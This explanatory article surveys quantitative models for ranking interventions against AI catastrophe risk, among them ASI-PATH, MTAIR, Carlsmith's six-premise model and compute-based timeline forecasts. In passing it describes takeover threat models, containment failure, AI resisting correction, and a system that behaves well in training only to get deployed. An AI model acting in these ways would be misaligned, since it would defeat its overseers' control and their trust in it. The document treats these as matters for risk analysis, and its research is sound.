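# Quantitative models of AI risk for comparing interventions

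## What these models calculate, with a small example

Quantitative models of AI risk compare how much different interventions would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. An intervention is any grant, research programme, law or agreement whose effect on that risk somebody wants to estimate. For example, a foundation can pay for technical safety research or policy work, and a government can set up testing institutes or negotiate a slowdown. Some researchers think a catastrophe is likely and others think the chance is remote, but it has never happened, so there is no statistical record of which interventions work. Funders and governments have to choose between them anyway. To compare them, a modeller writes down beliefs about how AI will develop, estimates what each intervention would change, and calculates which one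 lowers the chance of catastrophe most for its cost.

The most cost-effective work on AI risk depends on facts about the future that nobody knows yet. An undated grant abstract from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds such work, lists three: when human-level AI arrives, what architecture produces it, and whether something far more capable rapidly supersedes it. The abstract favours direct work on safety if human-level AI is close, and theory and building the field's capacity if it is distant.

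### The three uncertain inputs

Timelines are a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of advanced AI arrives. The date can depend heavily on how that level is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. A modeller who takes the date from one definition and the risk from the other can be wrong by 69 years, even without any real disagreement about the forecasts.

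Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one stated capability level to a much higher one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time between human-level and superintelligent AI: minutes to days is fast, months to years is moderate, and decades or more is slow. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, measures it by economic growth, and counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Sarma and colleagues note that the two measures give different answers if capabilities jump inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. Takeoff could then be fast by Bostrom's measure while the economy has barely changed.

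Alignment difficulty is how much safety work it takes before advanced AI reliably does what its developers intend, and it is the input with the least data behind it. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands a scale by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, which runs from "very easy" to "impossible". Experience with current systems has narrowed the range less than one might hope. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the task could still be as difficult as the Apollo Moon programme, and that little evidence so far rules this out. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes parts of the problem as easier than people had feared, but the hardest part as untouched because the models in question were not really superhuman. A sensible modeller therefore spreads probability over easy and hard cases.

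The three inputs are also correlated. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, gives two reasons to expect a faster takeoff if advanced AI comes soon. First, AI can improve software more quickly than it can improve chip designs or build chip factories, and the software feedback loop is likely to start first. Second, if each step in capability is hard to achieve, advanced AI will arrive later and progress after it will be slower. Modellers therefore assign probabilities to whole "worlds", each a combination of timelines, takeoff speed and difficulty.

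### From beliefs to a ranking

With the worlds laid out, the calculation is short. Take the probability of a world, multiply it by the fall in risk that the intervention brings about there, add up the products over all worlds, and divide by the cost:

**V(i) = Σ P(w) × [R(w) − R(w, i)] ÷ C(i)**

*w* is a world and P(*w*) is its probability. R(*w*) is the chance of catastrophe in that world if nobody acts, R(*w*, *i*) is the chance with intervention *i*, and C(*i*) is the cost of *i*. The sum runs over every world. The result is in percentage points of catastrophe probability per unit of money, or in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per unit of money.

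Forethought uses the same two factors, the probability of a timelines scenario and the expected impact in that scenario, which it calls leverage. When a model treats time as continuous, an integral replaces the sum. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) multiplies the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives at time *t* by the probability that things go well if it arrives then, integrates the product over *t*, and looks for the spending plan that maximizes the total.

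The term R(*w*, *i*) distinguishes these models from forecasts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for concern into six premises, starting with whether it will be feasible to build powerful, goal-directed systems. He put a rough subjective probability on each premise and arrived at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. This is an estimate of the risk, but a funder can't use it to rank two grants because nothing in it depends on how money is spent. Sarma and colleagues think this is part of why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. Someone who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

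### Four worlds and two interventions

An invented example shows the arithmetic. It combines short and long timelines with two levels of difficulty, giving four equally likely worlds. It omits takeoff speed to keep the table small. The two interventions cost the same. One is a research programme, which removes 2% of the risk in short-timeline worlds and 10% in long ones because it needs years to produce results. The other is a policy that delays AI development. It removes 10% of the risk in short-timeline worlds and 2% in long ones because extra time helps more when timelines are short.

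| World | Baseline risk | Research saves (points) | Delay saves (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, easy alignment | 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Short timelines, hard alignment | 60% | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Long timelines, easy alignment | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Long timelines, hard alignment | 40% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 28.75% | 1.48 | 1.98 |

Delay reduces risk by half a percentage point more than research does. Most of delay's total reduction comes from one row, the short and hard world, where there is a lot of risk to remove. Research likewise gets most of its total from the long and hard world.

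How much does the ranking depend on the even odds? Let *p* be the probability of short timelines, and keep easy and hard alignment equally likely. Research saves 0.7 points on average in short worlds and 2.25 in long ones; delay saves 3.5 and 0.45. The two come out equal when

**0.7p + 2.25(1 − p) = 3.5p + 0.45(1 − p)**

which gives *p* = 1.8 ÷ 4.6, or about 39%. This is a break-even value: the value of an input at which two interventions come out equally good. Below 39% research is the better buy, above it delay is.

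Break-even values are often more useful than the totals, because it is easier to judge whether the probability of short timelines is above or below 39% than to estimate it exactly. Someone who puts that probability at 50% should choose the same intervention as someone who puts it at 90%. People at 35% and 45% should choose different interventions, but neither loses much by following the other, since the gap between the interventions is under 0.3 points in both cases. Cost also has a break-even value. At a 50% probability of short timelines, research would match delay if it were about 25% cheaper.

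Some inputs don't affect which intervention ranks higher. Suppose short and long timelines stay equally likely, and the probability that alignment is hard varies by the same amount in both. If alignment is certain to be easy, research reduces risk by 0.35 points and delay reduces it by 0.55. If alignment is certain to be hard, the reductions are 2.6 and 3.4. Alignment difficulty changes the size of the benefit several times over, but delay always ranks higher, so in this example a funder choosing between the two would pay to learn about timelines but not about alignment difficulty.

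That conclusion depends on difficulty and timelines being independent in the example. If both stay at 50% overall, but alignment is hard in 65% of the long worlds and only 35% of the short ones, research comes out slightly ahead. Separate estimates for each input are therefore not enough. The Future of Life Institute abstract proposes a joint probability distribution for the same purpose, with numbers from existing timeline estimates, the record of past attempts to foresee problems, and elicitation (asking experts for probabilities or quantities by a fixed procedure).

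Forethought has published similar break-even values, comparing a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one where that happens by the end of 2035. One of its two estimators judged that the future, if AI does not take over, would be worth 29% more in the 2035 world, and the other judged 54%. On these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world, before considering how likely each world is. The estimators call several of the underlying numbers illegible guesses and say that the same exercise on another day could have favored the 2027 world.

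*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates a different threshold, the extinction risk at which a planner acting for society would be indifferent between having transformative AI and not having it. In one case with fairly high risk aversion, the planner accepts an immediate risk of at most about 0.0028%. The tolerable risk is far larger when risk aversion is low. Because the threshold depends on the planner's attitude to risk, evidence about AI alone cannot determine it.

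### Parameters, structure and repeated runs

The 39% came from varying a parameter, a number the user can change without altering the model's equations. A model's structure is what it contains and how its parts are connected. The model in Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) is nearly all structure. They drew a fault tree, a diagram from nuclear safety engineering with an accident at the top and the events that could combine to cause it branching out below. In their tree, a superintelligent AI causes catastrophe only if six conditions all hold, including that somebody builds an AI able to improve itself, containment fails, and attempts to give it safe goals fail. They attached interventions, such as review boards for risky research, to the branches these might affect. They left every event as simply true or false because putting defensible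 numbers on them would have taken much more research. Even without numbers, the tree implies that blocking any one of the six conditions would prevent the catastrophe, provided all six are necessary.

The four-world example assumes that a one-point reduction in risk is equally valuable in every world. If the long worlds resemble Forethought's 2035 scenario, and the savings there get the higher of the two estimated weights, 1.54, research comes to 2.08 and delay to 2.10. Delay's half-point advantage almost disappears, even though the assumptions about timelines, difficulty and what each intervention does are unchanged. The example also treats delay as removing risk inside a world, when a real delay would turn some short-timeline worlds into longer ones. Risk averages 35% in the short worlds and 22.5% in the long ones, so a policy that worked only in that way would have to move about 16 points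 of probability from short to long to save the same 1.98 points. A critic can more easily assess whether a given treaty or law could do that than whether it "removes 10% of the risk".

Most models have too many uncertain parameters to vary by hand, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They run the model many times, with inputs drawn from probability distributions, to get a distribution of results. In the example, one could draw the probability of short timelines evenly from the range 20% to 80% and keep everything else fixed. Delay would win in about 68% of the runs and research in the other 32%. The runs would show how often the ranking reverses, but the average savings would stay at 1.98 and 1.48, so a funder who cares only about the average would learn nothing new. The runs also don't test the equations, which are the same each time. To do that, modellers have to extend sensitivity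 analysis, which means changing inputs to see which ones affect the result, to the model's structure.

### Kinds of model

The existing models fall roughly into four kinds. Argument maps with probabilities break the case for catastrophe into claims and combine their probabilities. Carlsmith did this with six premises, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project set out to do it with a much larger set of linked disagreements. Simulations of compute and the economy, such as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), start from investment in chips and algorithms and project the resulting automation and growth. Cost-effectiveness spreadsheets start from a particular programme and its budget and estimate step by step how much risk the money removes. Models of spending or pacing over time cover when to act as well as what to act on. Cook and Corlouer look for the best yearly spending rate under three timelines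 and three levels of difficulty, while Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can both cap the monthly hazard rate (the chance that catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already) and limit how late AI arrives.

Few models contain every part. Epoch AI describes GATE as an integrated assessment model, meaning one that joins parts from several fields so that each affects the others. GATE does connect AI development to the economy, but it calculates quantities such as output, consumption and investment, not the probability of a catastrophe. In Gan's model, capability research, safety research and paying customers compete for the same computing power, but the rival that makes delay a disadvantage is represented only by a fixed deadline. Cook and Corlouer's model takes timelines from the user. Models can be integrated to different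 degrees, so it helps to check which terms in the formula a given model calculates and which it takes from the user.

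## Turning arguments about AI risk into a model that can be calculated

Turning a written argument about AI risk into a model requires listing the disputed claims, deciding which claims affect which others, assigning probabilities and calculating the result. Since 2016, modelers have done the first two steps fairly well but have found the probabilities much harder to get.

### Fault trees with places for interventions

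Barrett and Baum called their fault tree ASI-PATH, short for Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model. Logic gates connect each layer of events to the one above. An AND gate means that all the lower events have to happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the lower events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is one minus the product of their probabilities of not happening.

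In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe requires that superintelligence through self-improvement is possible and that an AI does improve itself. Containment must then fail, and so must attempts to give the AI safe goals. The AI must also not arrive at safe goals on its own, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Barrett and Baum assume, for the analysis only, that humanity's losing control is not catastrophic in itself. Their tree would therefore give a lower probability than a model that counts every permanent loss of control as a catastrophe.

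ASI-PATH represents interventions with decision nodes, which come from influence diagrams, a tool used in business and government decision analysis. A decision node is a box whose value somebody chooses. ASI-PATH has five: review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Arrows lead from these boxes to particular events low in the tree, with a separate arrow for each event because an intervention may affect some events more than others. For example, a review board might have a large effect on a big project to build brain-inspired AI, but little effect on AI that emerges from existing networks.

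Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, because the tree contains three approaches to safe goals, each of which can fail in five ways and in either of two periods (before or during takeoff). To compare safety research with review boards, a modeller would have to estimate all 30 effects and then the effects of the boards, which is probably why Barrett and Baum left the numbers for later.

Barrett and Baum were also unsure about some of the gates. The tree includes four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in before takeoff, and they did not know whether one would be enough or all four would have to work. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the designers fail about 6% of the time when one working measure is enough and about 94% of the time when all four are needed. Barrett and Baum labelled such gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability,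 so that the calculation includes uncertainty about the tree's structure as well as its parameters.

### A map of disagreements

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram that links hypotheses disputed among safety researchers to the scenarios and research approaches they favour or disfavour. The disputes include whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent pursuing goals or a collection of specialized services will do the same work better, whether capabilities will jump suddenly before or after general intelligence is reached, and whether current machine learning methods scale to human-level ability. Someone who expects a sudden jump, for instance, has less reason to rely on correcting mistakes along the way.

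According to its caveats, the map does not break arguments down exhaustively, and it omits important premises that safety researchers mostly share. It also omits timelines and deliberate misuse. When a reader asked about timelines, Cottier replied that he and Shah had chosen the scope partly out of personal interest and had not designed the map to guide what people should work on.

In 2021 another reader began to rebuild the diagram in belief-network software, planning to add numbers, and quickly found gaps. For example, it had no arrow from "ML scales to AGI" to "Many powerful AIs", a connection that seemed obvious. Cottier had earlier explained that a different arrow was left out to save on the diagram's "clutter budget", because the link was defensible but too weak to be worth drawing. Omitting weak links is sensible in a diagram meant for display, but in a calculated network a missing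 arrow means assuming that the two claims are related only through the remaining arrows. A few such omissions could remove the correlations that determine which intervention ranks higher.

### The modules of MTAIR

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project aimed to extend the Cottier–Shah map and make it computable. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and Cottier joined the team. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory provided initial funding. The team built the model in Analytica, a program in which boxes can hold formulas or probability distributions and be nested inside larger modules. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes the modules roughly in the order in which beliefs feed into one another.

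The model begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about how hard intelligence is to produce. These inform the module on routes to advanced AI, which also covers progress in hardware, AI research and neuroscience, and competition between developers. The takeoff module covers whether progress will be sudden, whether AI will improve itself, and whether capability will be concentrated in one system or spread over many. It also estimates how much faster the economy grows after takeoff.

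The next module covers learned optimization, the possibility that training produces a system whose goal differs from the one it was trained for. The usual comparison is with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced humans, who often pursue pleasure instead of reproduction. In the most worrying version, the AI performs well in training only so that it will be deployed.

MTAIR represents each safety research agenda as something that can succeed or fail, with effects on the chance that advanced AI resists correction. Some agendas aim to get alignment right before advanced AI arrives, while others aim to keep the AI correctable so that developers can repair faults as they appear. Takeoff speed matters more for the second kind, because a fast takeoff leaves little time for repairs. A funder who expects a fast takeoff should therefore value the two kinds of agenda differently,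 and the model can represent this difference.

The final module contains the failure modes. Misaligned AI requires that advanced AI arrives, that nobody aligns it in advance, and that nobody can correct it afterwards. Misalignment leads to one kind of catastrophe if a project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. MTAIR includes a simple economic model of this advantage, which compares the leading project's head start with the time it would need to produce more than half of world output. Suppose a project starts with 1% of world output and doubles its output every month while everyone else's stays constant. It passes half after about 6.6 months, so a seven-month lead would be enough but a three-month lead would not. The team treated this only as a bound, since political manipulation has brought people to power with far fewer resources.

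A separate branch covers loss of control without a single winner. Society may come to depend on AI systems that pursue slightly wrong objectives, many systems may fail together, or competition may destroy most of what people value even though every AI does what its owner wants. The team acknowledged that this branch's logic was more all-or-nothing than they thought justified, that it didn't allow for recovery from a temporary loss of control, and that it left out worlds where some advanced systems are aligned and others are not. The last omission matters for comparing interventions because a programme that helps only some developers produces such a world.

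### What the arrows mean

An arrow from A to B in MTAIR means that information about A changes the estimate of B. It does not necessarily mean that A causes B. In the module on analogies, for example, evidence about how humans evolved can change a forecast of takeoff speed, although no intervention can change how humans evolved.

A model whose arrows represent correlations rather than causes is fine for forecasting, but it can be badly wrong about the effects of interventions. Suppose half of AI companies are careful, with a 10% chance of a serious failure, and half are careless, with a 40% chance, so the average is 25%. Suppose also that 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones hire outside auditors, and that the audits have no effect on the risk. Someone who learns that a company has auditors should lower their estimate of its chance of failure from 25% to 16%, because the company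 is probably careful. But a law forcing every company to hire auditors would leave the average at 25%. An analyst who read the arrow from "audits" to "failure" as a cause would wrongly predict that the law lowers the average by nine percentage points.

Comparing interventions requires estimating the chance of catastrophe if somebody acts, but an informational arrow gives only the chance given that somebody observes something. Some of MTAIR's arrows represent causes, including many of those leading from safety research, but the team drew them the same way as the rest. They also described that part of the model as approximate because they were still working out how many of the agendas were supposed to reduce risk. Before using the network to rank grants, someone would have to decide which arrows still hold when an outsider forces a change.

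### How far the elicitation got

In 2021 the team said the quantitative half of MTAIR was still largely in the planning phase. It planned to ask experts for probabilities, let users replace them with their own, and run Monte Carlo simulations through to the failure modes. It also wanted to include what it called meta-uncertainties, such as how reliable long-range forecasts are in general and how likely the model is to have the wrong structure.

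The team decided to check first whether experts understood the questions the same way. They adapted a method from anthropology called pile sorting. Participants sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their groupings while an interviewer asks about them. When the team wrote this up, they had tried the method among themselves but not with outside experts. They also had no good way to summarize the results without a long qualitative discussion.

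The 2022 summary report describes software that can take in probability estimates, but the project did not produce a quantified model until 2023. The probabilities in that model came from people whom the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had asked to review a different, much shorter argument.

### Six steps and 9.15%

That shorter argument was Carlsmith's. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which presents the 2023 model, puts his premises into Analytica and lets users set the probability of each. They concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, AIs with advanced capabilities that can plan and that understand their strategic situation. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps hold:

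1. It becomes feasible to build APS systems by a chosen date, by default 2070.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look useful.
4. Developers deploy misaligned systems anyway, and these are able to do damage on a global scale.
5. The human response fails to stop them from taking over.
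6. The takeover destroys humanity's potential or severely curtails it.

The chance of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities, so small differences in the same direction at each step compound into a large difference in the result. If all six probabilities were equal, Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% would correspond to about 61% per step, and the reviewers' median of 9.15% to about 67%. Raising each probability by six percentage points therefore nearly doubles the risk. A few reviewers have no overall estimate because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem.

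Because the model multiplies the probabilities of its steps, reducing any one of them by a tenth reduces the total probability by a tenth. A cut of a given number of percentage points therefore lowers the total most when it applies to the least likely step. Taking 4 points off a 40% step has the same effect as taking 9.5 points off a 95% step. The model has no decision nodes, so users who want to compare interventions have to estimate by hand how much each one would change the probability of a step.

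Because the reviewers disagreed widely, the model also represents their disagreement as a distribution. It fits a curve to the reviewers' answers for each of the six steps, then repeatedly draws one value from each curve and multiplies the six values together. The result is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over the probability of catastrophe. The article reports that about 10% of experts put the risk above 17% and about 5% put it above 27%, but these percentages come from the fitted curves, not from a count of reviewers. A later passage, which seems to use another run, puts 10% of experts above 15% and half of them below 1%.

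Half the experts are below 1%, while the reviewers' median was 9.15%. Much of this gap comes from how medians behave when uncertain probabilities are multiplied. If two steps each have a probability of 50%, the total is 25%. If each step's probability is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 9%. The article shows the same effect with Carlsmith's numbers. As the uncertainty around each step grows, the median drops from 5% to about 0.75% while the mean hardly changes. Comparing interventions by expected reduction in risk requires the mean, which can be high even when the median is low.

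The mean is stable only if the steps are independent, which the model assumes and the article concedes is probably wrong. In the two-step example, suppose both steps are 10% or both are 90%. The possible products are then 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Experts who are pessimistic about alignment may well be pessimistic about the human response too, so independent draws could understate the average risk. (The chain form matters as well: if survival needs several things to go right, more uncertainty moves the median the other way.)

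### Weighing a detailed argument against its track record

A detailed argument can be wrong even when each of its steps looks sound. The 2023 model therefore lets users add "outside view" considerations, which are based on how similar arguments have turned out. Some of these raise the estimate. For example, humans displaced other species because they were more intelligent, and AI might displace humans for the same reason. Others lower the estimate, because predictions of catastrophe have often failed, as have predictions that a technology would transform society, including earlier ones about AI. Users rate from 0 to 1 how strongly these considerations support predicting a catastrophe, then choose how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's steps.

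The choice of weights changes the estimate considerably. If the steps give 9.15% and the outside view gives 2%, a simple weighted average is about 7.4% when the steps count three times as much as the outside view, and about 5.6% when the two count equally. Participants at a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside view more influence than the default setting does, but nobody has a way to measure the right ratio.

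But the ratio may not matter for ranking interventions. A grant affects the steps but not humanity's record of failed predictions. At three to one, a four-point reduction in the detailed estimate becomes three points in the combined one, and at equal weights it becomes two. The effects of all other interventions on these steps shrink by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The weight does affect whether AI risk deserves the money more than, say, pandemic preparedness.

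The workshop participants had more trouble with the steps themselves. Step 3 can be true while some developers have aligned systems and others do not, and the aligned systems might help defend against the rest. Anyone estimating the later steps then has to average over worlds with capable defenders, with early warnings, or with a misaligned system that appears without warning. The participants suggested splitting the step in two, one for how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and one for how hard aligned ones are to build. They also pointed out that most published timelines are for artificial general intelligence, which may arrive before or after APS systems, so a user who copies such a date into step 1 may be using a date for the wrong kind of system.

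### Extracting the model automatically

Building these models by hand is slow. *AMTAIR* (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), a thesis project, uses language models to turn texts into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked claims with a table of probabilities for each claim. A language model first picks out the claims and the links between them, without numbers. The software then lists the probabilities the network needs, and a language model fills them in from the text. Separating these stages lets a person check the structure before any probabilities are added. It also shows how many probabilities a network needs, since a claim that depends on three others, each true or false, requires eight conditional probabilities.

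Few texts contain that many. The project's test example is a short passage about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, in which people "usually" don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The finished network gives a 1% chance that the sprinkler runs in the rain, which is a strong reading of "usually". It also gives a 20% chance of rain, a figure that appears nowhere in the passage.

The published table for this example also contains an error. It lists the overall probability of wet grass as 32% and of a running sprinkler as 45%, but the conditional probabilities in the table imply roughly the reverse. The project reports that each pair of probabilities passed a check that it adds up to one, but that check cannot catch this kind of mistake. A reader can find it by hand in a three-claim network, but that would be much harder in a large one.

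The larger trial used Carlsmith's report, from which the software extracted 23 claims and 29 links. The 2023 model reduced the same report to six numbers. Neither version is simply the correct one, and a second run of the software might produce a third, since language models can give different structures for the same text. The thesis's *Conclusion* reports that the system handles unstated assumptions and complicated conditionals poorly, and describes its validation as preliminary. For now, the extracted structures are probably more useful than the probabilities because they give an expert a draft to correct.

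### Asking language models for the answer

Researchers can also skip the network and ask a language model for the risk directly. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and each model answered it five times at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

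The 241 answers are a poor substitute for a panel of experts. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations refer to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Treating the answers as independent judgments would fix the average to within about half a percentage point, which is far too precise. The models' 10% is close to the Carlsmith reviewers' 9.15%, but this is weak confirmation, because the models may be repeating published estimates and because the survey question has no deadline and covers any catastrophe from AI. The estimates also depend on which models are asked: the typical answer rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, while longer reasoning barely changed it.

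Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use language models more narrowly in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, an organization that builds risk models for harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and they use language models to estimate single steps of an attack after comparing the results with human experts' answers. Language models are attractive because having human experts estimate one complete attack scenario took SaferAI eight weeks and about $10,000. On that scenario, the language models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but the models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were more conservative. One scenario is a limited test, but even that isn't possible for extinction, because there is no agreed human answer to compare with.

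### Estimating the steps or the outcome

Murray and colleagues break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. Experts estimate these quantities on their own, then discuss and revise their answers. A simulation combines the estimates. The method assumes that people estimate small steps better than total damage, which critics have disputed.

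There is some evidence that people estimate a quantity better when they break it into parts. Experts in SaferAI's workshops said narrower questions were easier to think about, and a standard textbook on elicitation cites several older studies in which this approach gave better estimates. It may also make errors easier to spot. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. But this test involved only one expert, in a field with many past incidents to draw on, and it would be hard to repeat for the chance that humanity fails to stop an AI takeover.

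The paper itself lists drawbacks of modelling in detail. An expert who is asked whether a state could break into a network can draw on everything known about how often states succeed. If the modeller replaces that question with a list of specific methods, the estimate leaves out any method missing from the list. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so the combined number may not describe any possible attack.

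In a public exchange about the method, one critic argued that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly. If attacks become very profitable, more people will attack, and if losses mount, companies will improve their defences and governments may step in. An expert estimating the total can account for these reactions, but SaferAI's models leave them out because they treat their parameters as independent and hold defences constant. The critic also doubted that agreement on narrow questions was a good sign. If experts agree on every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, which the organizers decided without them.

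SaferAI replied that experts often disagree because they picture different scenarios, and that asking narrow questions gets them to answer the same question. A single overall estimate also doesn't show where the risk comes from or which safeguard would reduce it most. But the team conceded that the gains from narrow questions might be lost when the answers are combined, and said they were taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control, the kind of catastrophe that MTAIR and Carlsmith were concerned with.

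Whether to ask experts for the overall risk or break it into steps probably depends on the size of the intervention. Experts can estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without an international treaty, and the difference between their answers includes reactions to the treaty that a chain of steps would leave out. This doesn't work for a single grant that lowers the risk by one basis point, from 10% to 9.99%, because experts round their answers by far more than that. A modeller instead has to ask how likely the funded research is to produce a usable method, how likely developers are to adopt it, and which step it would then affect.

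Researchers can also use each approach to check the other. SaferAI intends to collect both kinds of estimate and use the experts' overall judgments to find where its chains of steps are unrealistic. At the time of the exchange it had not done so, because it lacked the time and the money to pay the cybersecurity experts.

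## Setting timelines and takeoff speed from computing power

The first of Carlsmith's six steps, when building advanced AI becomes feasible, is easier to calculate than the others because researchers have decades of data on computing power. Most quantitative timelines start from those data. The modeller estimates how much computing power it takes to train an AI of a given ability, then projects when developers will have that much. Extending the projection to a much higher level of ability gives the takeoff speed.

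### Effective compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. But a FLOP count doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same result from less computation. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for those improvements. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

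Effective compute is the product of how much developers spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficient the algorithms are. If spending doubles in a year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows sevenfold.

### Epoch's Direct Approach

Epoch AI published its Direct Approach in 2023 to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It used measurements of how language models improve with scale, whereas Ajeya Cotra's earlier and better-known forecast compared AI systems with the human brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the Direct Approach step by step and tests its inputs.

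The calculation begins with a scaling law. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word):

**L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ**

*N* is the number of weights in the language model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The remainder, *L* − *E*, measures the statistical difference between the model's writing and human writing, and it shrinks as training compute grows.

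Epoch then needed a threshold at which this remainder is small enough. Imagine a judge who reads a scientific text token by token and has to decide whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. The smaller the remainder, the less evidence each token provides. An ideal judge needs roughly ln 9 ÷ (*L* − *E*) tokens to become 90% sure. Human judges use evidence less efficiently, so Epoch multiplies this number by a slowdown factor, φ. If the judge would need more tokens than a typical paper contains, ψ, Epoch counts the AI's papers as indistinguishable from a scientist's and assumes that the AI is as good at science. In simplified form, the condition is

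**φ × ln 9 ÷ (L − E) ≥ ψ**

If φ is 50, near the middle of Epoch's range, and a paper is 10,000 tokens long, the remainder has to fall to about 0.011. Under DeepMind's formula, that takes roughly 3 × 10³² FLOP, or 30 million times Epoch's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest run to date.

The last step is to estimate when developers can afford such a run. Epoch projected algorithmic efficiency, spending and hardware separately, and limited spending to a share of world output. It also lowered the probability that transformative AI needs little compute, since runs of 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced it. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

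Convergence Analysis changed the two judgment-based inputs in Epoch's online version:

| Change to the inputs | Median date |
|---|---|
| Epoch's own values (φ between 6.6 and 433) | 2033 |
| φ between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| φ between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| ψ ten times larger | 2057 |

The ranges for φ run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The dates move so far because the remainder falls very slowly as compute grows. With DeepMind's exponents, the remainder is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.15, so a threshold ten times stricter requires about three million times as much compute. Sharper judges and longer text have the same effect if they make the threshold equally strict, because only the ratio of ψ to φ matters.

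Epoch later found that DeepMind's formula did not fit DeepMind's own data and estimated new values for its parameters. When Convergence Analysis put these into a version of Epoch's code with somewhat different assumptions, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. Correcting the best-measured input therefore changed the date by one decade, while plausible changes to φ changed it by up to four decades. Epoch had proposed an experiment to measure φ but had not measured it.

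Epoch treated the compute requirement as an upper bound, because an AI could transform science before it could write papers that pass for human ones. The mathematical results that OpenAI released from an internal model in October 2026 support that reading, since their value did not depend on whether the writing seemed human. The Direct Approach also predates much of the progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Such training can greatly improve a model's coding or mathematics without making it better at imitating text. Forecasters now rely more on the tasks AI can complete.

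### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended the projection beyond the first powerful systems. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them.

Davidson first set a training requirement, the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every task. His central value, drawing on Cotra's comparisons with the brain, was 10³⁶ FLOP using 2022 algorithms. He then set the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all tasks than one that can do 20% of them. His central value was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, developers cross this gap in four years.

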